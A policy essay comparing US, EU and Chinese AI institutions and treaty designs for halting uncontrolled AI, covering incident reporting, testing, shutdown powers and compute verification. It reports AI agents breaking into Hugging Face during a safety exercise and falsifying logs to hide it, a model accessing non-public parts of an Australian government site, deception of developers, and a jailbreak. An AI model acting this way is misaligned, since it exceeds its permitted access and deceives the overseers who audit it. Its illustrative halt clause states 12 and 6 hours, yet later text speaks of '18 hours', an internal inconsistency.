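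A smaller arrangement between Britain and Canada is closer to functional equivalence. The two governments agreed in October to work on interoperable AI security standards "to enable recognition" of good practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). This could eventually let a British assessment count in Canada, even if the two countries used different assessors. But Britain and Canada already share intelligence, so they can accept each other's work far more easily than the United States and China can.

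### Which texts could a reviewer apply?

A reviewer comparing two countries' institutions needs to know what the institutions must do and how well they must do it. The table shows whether the main texts specify both.

| Text | Main task | What a reviewer would still need | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Oversee compliance with duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A standard for measures on companies | Yes, once in force | Conference of the Parties, using national reports |
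| Lima statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | A definition of control | No | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel | Warn the other country of serious incidents | A list of incidents, a deadline and the contents of a warning | No published duty | Nobody |
| Shenzhen understanding | Involve humans in major military operations | An agreed text | No | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Evaluate models, report incidents and be able to shut models down | Thresholds and deadlines | No | Nobody, though the public could use the repository |
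| Decision on autonomous weapons | None yet | The instrument itself | Undecided | Undecided |

Only Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention describes an institution's task and qualities well enough for a general judgement of equivalence. It is of limited use for preventing uncontrolled deployment, because the convention excludes defence and lets parties exempt national security. A few other provisions would support a narrow judgement. A reviewer with access could tell whether a country had an automatic nuclear launch system, or whether its whistleblower channel protected the people who used it.

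None of the texts requires a government to be able to stop a dangerous AI system within a given time, so a country where no official has the power to stop one could comply with all of them.

The incident channel would be the easiest to improve, because the two governments have already agreed on the basic task. They could decide which incidents require a warning, how soon it is due and what it must contain, while letting each country choose the office that sends it.

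## Could American, Chinese and European institutions do the same job for frontier AI?

A government can warn a rival about an AI accident only if someone has reported it to the government. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing therefore depends on each country's domestic laws, as would any stronger agreement. To prevent uncontrolled deployment, each party would have to perform at least five functions: learn of serious incidents, test models before release, stop a dangerous model, secure models against theft or escape, and keep humans in major military decisions.

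The table compares the three systems as of December 2026. Its last row covers EU member states, because they run their own armed forces.

| Function | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of incidents | State laws, no general federal duty | Developers of the largest models must report to the Commission | Fast reporting of cybersecurity incidents, unclear for other AI failures |
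| Testing before release | Voluntary federal testing, often used | Developers must test, and the Commission can run its own evaluations | Compulsory assessment before public launch, mainly of content |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Export controls, used in June 2026 on doubtful authority | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, apparently untried | Officials can suspend services, with no known case involving a dangerous frontier model |
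| Securing models | Mostly voluntary | Legal duty of adequate cybersecurity | General cybersecurity law, little public detail on models |
| Humans in military decisions | A published directive on weapons | National policies and legal reviews | Stated policy, few published procedures |

### Learning of serious incidents

American developers have no general federal duty to report AI accidents, so the main duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. California's officials may forward reports to the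 federal government but don't have to, so the state's reporting system is a poor basis for a channel that federal officials are supposed to run.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is the only incident that requires no harm, and it counts only if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

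The Californian law contains a small example of functional equivalence. If a federal reporting rule is "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter, the emergency office may designate it, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines. Developers have two days to report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for some other harms.

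China has the shortest deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. But the rules cover damage to networks, data and services above certain thresholds, such as a leak of a million people's personal data. They might not cover an incident in which a model resisted its developers without damaging anything, and China does not appear to have a separate reporting duty for such cases.

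Weak reporting is common elsewhere too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose leaders come from Renmin University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so some countries may be better prepared than they look.

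### Testing models before release

The United States has a substantial record of testing, nearly all of it voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that all five major American developers now take part, but that the center has no permanent legal standing.

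Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another route. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

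The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders can't easily judge these risks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) which models it covered. A foreign government would have trouble accepting these tests as equivalent to its own without knowing which models they cover.

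The White House accord of 29 September adds more layers of checking but no legal duty. Six companies signed it, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The government appoints no auditor and the accord prescribes no common method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

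In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and asking for access to source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But it does not approve models before release, and by December it had held the power to evaluate them for only four months.

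Of the three, China has the system closest to licensing. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file the model with the authorities. Under technical requirements from 2024, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The requirements list 31 risks, mostly about content, such as incitement, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

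A model could pass this assessment and still be good at breaking into computers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, does cover loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance, not law. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also promised to test their models for safety, much as the American companies did in the accord. There is little public evidence on whether Chinese officials test for dangerous capabilities themselves. They may do so in secret. American officials also keep some of their testing secret, but they have published a count of their tests.

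All three governments can therefore claim that somebody tests models before release, but the tests cover different things. A Chinese test for forbidden content and an American test for hacking ability are not equivalent for preventing uncontrolled deployment, even if both are run well.

### Stopping a dangerous model

The United States gave the clearest demonstration on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order had ruled out compulsory licences. That day, a Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

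The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that made Fable suitable for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Late in June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report any malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

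This showed that an American official could get a model off the market within hours. Whether he had the legal power is another matter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful:

- The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the ban covered almost all foreigners.
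- Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the export rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code just because someone might reconstruct the code with great effort. A challenge from the customer side reached a federal court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

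Just Security argues that the administration would need a statute to make prior approval compulsory, but in practice it may not need to compel companies. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reasonably questions whether such a request is voluntary when the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

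The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Other governments could rely more easily on an American institution with such a power, since a later administration could not drop it as quietly. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight after the Democrats' victories in November, but hearings alone would not create the power.

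European law is much clearer, but there is much less evidence of how it is enforced. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It appears never to have used this power. Something similar has worked at the national level, though. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while keeping it available elsewhere.

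China's rules on generative AI let officials suspend a service for serious violations, and the government has other ways to control companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores, and it did not return for about 18 months. A government that can do this could probably shut down a chatbot too. But there is no well-documented case of Chinese officials halting a frontier model because it was dangerous, so outsiders do not know who would decide, on what evidence or how fast.

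These powers are also all limited because they mostly concern products. The June directive stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models, but American staff could have kept running them. The EU can remove a model from its market, but it cannot switch off a copy in a Californian laboratory. China's rules on generative AI exclude research that a company does not offer to the public, although Chinese officials may be able to intervene informally. A model that escapes during a test could therefore be dangerous before any of the published powers clearly applied.

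### Securing models against theft or escape

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. The EU has the plainest rule, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. "Adequate" is vague, but the Commission can ask for evidence and impose a fine.

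The Californian law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Outsiders can then compare the developers' promises, but the law sets no minimum standard. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed federal defence and intelligence agencies to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped a planned standing export control on model weights, along with the rest of a Biden-era rule, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had no ready-made category for Anthropic's models.

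China's cybersecurity law requires network operators to grade their systems by importance and protect them accordingly. This probably covers a large AI developer's computers, but China has published little about protecting model weights specifically. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Theft is not a concern for those models, and testing before release matters more because officials cannot stop people from using a model once thousands have downloaded it.

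Keeping a model from escaping is a different task from keeping thieves out. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to Reuters, as quoted by VOA. The accord two months later, though voluntary, was right to ask companies specifically to stop their models from accessing systems in unintended ways.

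### Keeping humans in major military decisions

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. Because it is departmental policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without Congress.

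China says that humans should control weapons. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would be allowed. China has not published an equivalent of the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell what a Chinese officer must do before using an autonomous weapon.

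European governments set their own policies on military AI, which the EU's AI Act does not cover. France's defence ethics committee, for example, advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under a commander's control.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, offers a more concrete comparison. China and all EU members are parties to the protocol. In Sweden, a delegation that includes lawyers, doctors and weapons experts conducts the reviews, while other countries use defence ministry lawyers. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed forces have reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. China is legally bound to conduct reviews but has published very little about how it does so. The legal basis for a country's reviews is therefore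 a poor guide to how much outsiders know about them.

AI also makes weapons reviews less reliable. If a drone's software changes a month after a reviewer approves it, the reviewer's conclusion may no longer be correct. A program that recommends targets to a general or advises a president to start a war could influence a major military decision more than any drone, but it may never receive a weapons review because officials do not regard it as a weapon.

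Private companies can set their own limits, but these may not last if a government objects. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. A judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Whatever the merits, a foreign government would be unwise to count a contractor's terms of use as part of the American system of human control.

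### An agent in Australia's health statistics

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was training and evaluating internally entered non-public parts of an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and an Australian review later found that no sensitive personal data was accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly confirmed the intrusion in September.

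Suppose the same thing happened to a developer in each of the three systems:

- In California, the developer would have 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services, if this was a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, so it would probably count only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Otherwise the company might not have to tell any American authority.
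- In France, the developer would report to the AI Office without undue delay, or within five days if it had signed the code and the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, and generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report.
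- In Beijing, the developer would have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator about a sufficiently damaging cybersecurity incident. The rules focus on harm to China's own networks and interests, so they may not cover a harmless intrusion abroad. Officials might still hear about it through informal contacts that outsiders cannot see.

None of these rules requires anyone to tell Australia. The developer could do so voluntarily, and the developer's government could pass on a warning if it knew.

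Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system and done serious damage. The ministry would have about two hours to report the incident internally, and Beijing could ask Washington for an explanation the same day. The American company might still have two weeks to tell California, and the federal official who responded to Beijing might know nothing about the incident. If relations were tense, Chinese officials could easily think the official was lying.

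### Domestic duties and shared terms

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then, he said, could they agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents. He also expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

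This seems right, and it leaves governments plenty of freedom in choosing institutions. An American statute could send the reports to CAISI while a Chinese regulation sent them to the internet regulator. But the companies' deadline would have to be shorter than the governments' deadline for warning each other, because a promise to notify Beijing within a day would do little good if developers had 15 days to notify anyone.

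The experts VOA interviewed already differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover an intrusion like the Australian one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. Under his threshold, the Australian case would have gone unreported. Triolo's would produce more warnings and more embarrassment, but near misses are the least harmful way to learn that a developer's controls are failing.

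Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst, argues that the United States and China need shared terms for the risks but not identical policies. This applies functional equivalence to vocabulary, and it is more achievable than a common regulator, though still some way off. The White House has told officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", while Beijing calls the subject AI. The World Internet Conference's report defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption, infringement of rights or loss of property. An American official using Triolo's trigger might report a harmless intrusion as a routine incident, and a Chinese official using the report's definition might reasonably assume that it had caused damage.

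## How could a treaty on uncontrolled AI define the job and leave the institutions open?

Shared terms would help American and Chinese officials understand each other's warnings, but would not require either government to be able to stop an uncontrolled AI. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would require this. The drafts differ mainly in how much they set at the international level and in who decides whether a country's institutions are good enough.

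### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. Each country would regulate its own companies through whatever agency it liked. The scheme, which they call jurisdictional certification, has four parts:

1. The organisation works with national regulators to set minimum standards.
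2. It examines each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them. This would probably include results, as in the Financial Action Task Force's evaluations.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export AI chips to them.
4. In the strictest version, a country qualifies for a certificate only if it has put these trade restrictions into its own law.

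The last part addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a violator usually takes political will and each government would rather leave the job to another. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to change their laws to avoid them. But Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes a sample standard that would have each country license AI models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The paper suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and draw in others through trade.

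The scheme borrows from three existing systems:

- Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It does not punish anyone, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short.
- Shipping. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from a state that does badly.
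- Finance. The model here is the Financial Action Task Force, with its evaluations and its grey list.

Aviation gives the best idea of what an assessor would do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a checklist on which a state lists its own aviation regulations, with their titles and dates, and the assessor marks whether they meet ICAO's standards. Using another FAA checklist, assessors look in the file on an airline's certification for particular documents, such as a record of the formal application meeting. They can do this whether the officials who certified the airline work for a ministry or an independent regulator.

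China already applies a test of this kind to foreign governments. Its civil aviation law recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the requirements for it were "equal to or above the minimum standards" of ICAO, as Trager and colleagues point out. This is a useful precedent because Chinese officials rely on foreign regulators in a field where mistakes can kill people.

The evidence that such systems work is weaker. Trager and colleagues note that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and training would have made flying safer anyway, so the figures don't measure how much the audits contributed.

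AI also differs from aviation because a government might gain a military or commercial advantage from weak controls on AI, while none gains from unsafe airlines. A port can detain a ship, but an AI model crosses borders as a file, and an importer may not know which AI helped design a product. The threat of lost trade would probably work on a small country that wants to sell software, but much less well on the United States or China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

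The scheme leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI because arms control is slow and often fails. That was a reasonable choice in 2023, but a government could escape the rules by putting a dangerous project under military command.

The organisation would monitor companies on behalf of governments that cannot afford a capable regulator, and would help other governments build one. This part of the design is worth copying in any treaty where everyone's safety depends on the weakest country. ICAO does something similar. After a 2016 audit found a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

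### Other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds its own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would choose a threshold of computing power and audit every model above it, including military ones. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

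The treaty lets each government decide how to impose the pause, but it assumes that each has an institute the others trust. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no official national institute when they wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The treaty could accept those five as equivalent. It would be harder to resolve a disagreement in which the American institute approves an American model that the Chinese bodies consider unacceptable. Institutes may get deep access only to models from their own country, so each would have to accept the other's results largely on trust.

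*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes four institutions. One is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to build frontier models. The other three would regulate AI. Countries would require risk assessments before large training runs, and perhaps eventually official approval. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these national regulatory systems. Under a separate chip agreement, a country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

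Chips give more leverage than finished goods because so few companies can make them. Belfield counts between one and three suppliers at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. But this leverage belongs mainly to the United States and its allies, so it gives other countries little power over American projects. It also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Domestic rules have proved fragile too. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

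The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and track AI chips to check compliance. Each government would still choose the police, courts and agencies that enforce the ban. This draft sets the most rules internationally because it is meant to stop a kind of development altogether. Its drafters concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

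Villalobos and Maas, two legal scholars, prefer a framework convention, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Governments would first agree on general duties and an institution, then add detailed protocols, as they did for climate change. To keep the convention from staying vague, Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. The biological weapons treaty shows this risk, since its parties put off verification in 1972 and still have none.

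| Design | Fixed internationally | Left to each state | Who judges equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Minimum standards, trade restrictions | The regulator and its procedures | The international organisation |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Threshold, audits, duty to pause | How to impose the pause | The safety institutes |
| Domestic rules with an agency and a chip agreement | Safeguards, conditions for buying chips | The regulator and its procedures | The international agency |
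| Superintelligence draft | A ban on large training runs, chip tracking | Domestic enforcement | A verification body of the coalition |
| Framework convention | General duties at first, protocols later | Nearly everything until there are protocols | An institution that the convention would set up |

Most of these designs need an international body that both the United States and China accept. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" makes American membership unlikely for now. But the two countries could agree on what a duty requires before they agree on a permanent body to judge compliance.

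### Three ways to write one duty

Suppose negotiators want every party to be able to halt a dangerous model. They could write the duty in three ways. The texts and their figures are illustrative.

**A bare objective.** "Each Party shall prevent the uncontrolled deployment of AI systems from its territory."

**A functional standard.**

1. Each Party shall give at least one official the legal power to stop anyone in its territory, including its own agencies, from training, running or distributing an AI model.
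2. That official shall not be responsible for the project in question.
3. The official shall decide within 12 hours of receiving credible evidence of danger. The operator shall stop every copy it controls within 6 hours of an order. An appeal shall not suspend the order.
4. Someone else shall review the order within seven days and may lift it.
5. Twice a year, observers from other Parties shall choose a date and a scenario, and the Party shall carry out a halt in front of them.

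A treaty clause that prescribes an agency could read, "Each Party shall establish by statute an independent AI authority with the power to halt AI models. Its members shall serve fixed terms, and the government shall not dismiss them without cause."

Suppose one party has an independent regulator whose orders companies can challenge in court. The other has a ministry that acts on executive orders and that no court can overrule.

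| Text | Independent regulator | Ministry acting on executive orders |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objective | No clear breach until a disaster | No clear breach until a disaster |
| Functional standard | Fails if a court can suspend its orders, or if nobody can halt military projects | Fails if it runs the project itself, or if nobody else reviews its orders |
| Prescribed agency | Passes, even if it has never halted anything | Fails, even if it can halt a model in an hour |

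A treaty that stated only its objective would be the easiest to sign but the hardest to check, and the two governments might not mean the same thing by it. War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, observes of earlier talks on cyberspace that words such as "responsibility" and "security" often do not translate across geopolitical divides. The word "uncontrolled" could easily cause the same problem.

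A treaty that required an independent agency would rule out a ministry, however well the ministry worked. It might also exclude the United States, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress might not be able to give the leaders of an AI authority the protection from removal that the treaty would require.

Under the functional standard, both governments would probably have to change something, but neither would have to rewrite its constitution. The first country's legislature could keep the right of appeal and provide that a halt stays in force while an appeal is pending. If the regulator had no authority over the armed forces, the government could give a defence official the power to stop military projects, as long as that official did not run them.

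The ministry would probably act fast enough, but it would have a conflict of interest over projects it sponsors, because the person with the strongest reason to continue would decide whether to stop. The government could give the power to stop those projects to a different ministry or to ruling-party inspectors. A senior official could carry out the review in paragraph 4. That would protect companies less well than a court would, and the parties might reasonably disagree about it, but protecting companies is a different function from stopping a dangerous model.

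The American shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have met the time limits but failed paragraph 1, because the order covered only foreign users and its legal basis was doubtful. If an exercise tested the legal order to shut down as well as the off switch, a government that relied on improvised powers would discover such flaws before an emergency.

The 18 hours in paragraph 3 are a guess. Nuclear inspectors base their timetable on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts. Nobody has a comparable, agreed estimate of how long a model would need to copy itself beyond its developer's reach. Early exercises would at least show how quickly governments can act, so negotiators would not choose a limit that no government could meet.

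An exercise also can't prove that officials would act when they had strong reasons not to. A ministry might readily stop a test model but hesitate to stop the best product of the country's leading company in the middle of a race. Observers should therefore also ask for examples of real halts, especially ones that a powerful company or agency opposed. The treaty should keep the bare objective alongside the functional standard, so that a government can't fulfill its duty just by passing exercises.

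### What could outsiders observe?

In an exercise, observers could read the order, time it, and watch a data centre's power use fall as the chips stopped. But to tell whether someone had started another copy elsewhere, they would also need to know where the country's large collections of chips are and what those chips are doing.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to being usable. Several work now, at least for rough purposes:

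- Billing records. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. The records do not cover a developer's own data centre.
- Types of work. Software can tell AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.
- Electricity and heat. Large training runs use a lot of power steadily, and infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate modelling.

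An accuracy of 95 per cent would be good enough to choose where to send inspectors, but not to accuse a government. If 10 out of 1,000 large computing jobs were undeclared AI training, and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of the undeclared jobs and about 50 of the others by mistake.

Electricity use also reveals the largest projects much more easily than small ones. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, which would be too much to hide. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to research that Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly what 120 American homes use. Yet some of the proposed treaties would cover a model like BLOOM, because training it took around 4 × 10²³ calculations by a standard estimate.

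The tools a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. They include meters inside the chips that count calculations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Some current chips contain counters, but their makers designed these to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure hardware controls would take from 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

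For now, governments mostly depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found no independent technical check in the EU, the United States or Britain on the computing power developers report. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify a treaty, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally changes to the hardware.

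Joint tests could provide another kind of evidence. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This showed that two governments can examine the same model, though these two were close allies and the companies had agreed. Britain's institute has warned that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A joint test could therefore give officials a reason to halt a model, but a good result would not prove that they should let it continue.

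Ansari argues that hardware controls only need to reveal interference, not prevent it, much as nuclear inspectors use seals that show when someone has opened a container. This seems the right standard for a treaty, because it gives the other parties time to ask questions. It works less well for halting a model, because evidence that someone broke a seal last month would be useless if the model had escaped the same day.

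### Secrecy

Governments may refuse inspections because a rival's inspectors could learn how to build better models. In jurisdictional certification, the domestic regulator examines the company and shows the international body only what that body needs to judge the regulator. Trager and colleagues call the regulator a "firewall" in this role. They also suggest copying how the International Atomic Energy Agency handles foreign intelligence, with confidentiality agreements and access for very few staff.

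The firewall also hides the regulator's mistakes. Some technical checks would reveal less and so need less trust. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. The halting exercise could likewise use a harmless model on real equipment.

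Compliance is harder to check for military projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence because governments often do not publish the rules, so outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. A party could privately show other governments who has the power to halt a military model, and let them watch an exercise at a site of its choosing, but that would not prove that it had no other sites. A treaty that covered military AI would therefore have to accept some risk of cheating, but leaving military AI out would exempt the most secretive projects.

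### Rapid change

Any technical rule could be out of date within a year or two. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in five years. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power.

Lawyers sometimes reply that international law can handle new technology because its rules are general. Just Security calls this "evolutionary interpretation" and gives the example of the laws of war, which apply to weapons of any technology. This approach would work for a duty to be able to halt dangerous models, because the duty would still make sense if developers stopped using today's methods. But it can't update a numerical threshold, because no judge could work out the new number from the old one.

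The numbers should therefore go in an annex that the parties can change without a new treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review thresholds once a year or every couple of months. National laws should refer to the current annex rather than copy it, to avoid the delays that followed the listing of Novichok agents.

### Disputed thresholds

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. By Belfield's figures, the lowest threshold would cover GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and the highest is a little below GPT-4. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers disagree about what to measure instead, and about whether officials must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe.

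A low AI threshold would cover many harmless models, and a high one could miss a small model with a dangerous ability. Inspectors have used the nuclear figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades even though it is also disputed, but the choice of an AI threshold matters more than that comparison suggests.

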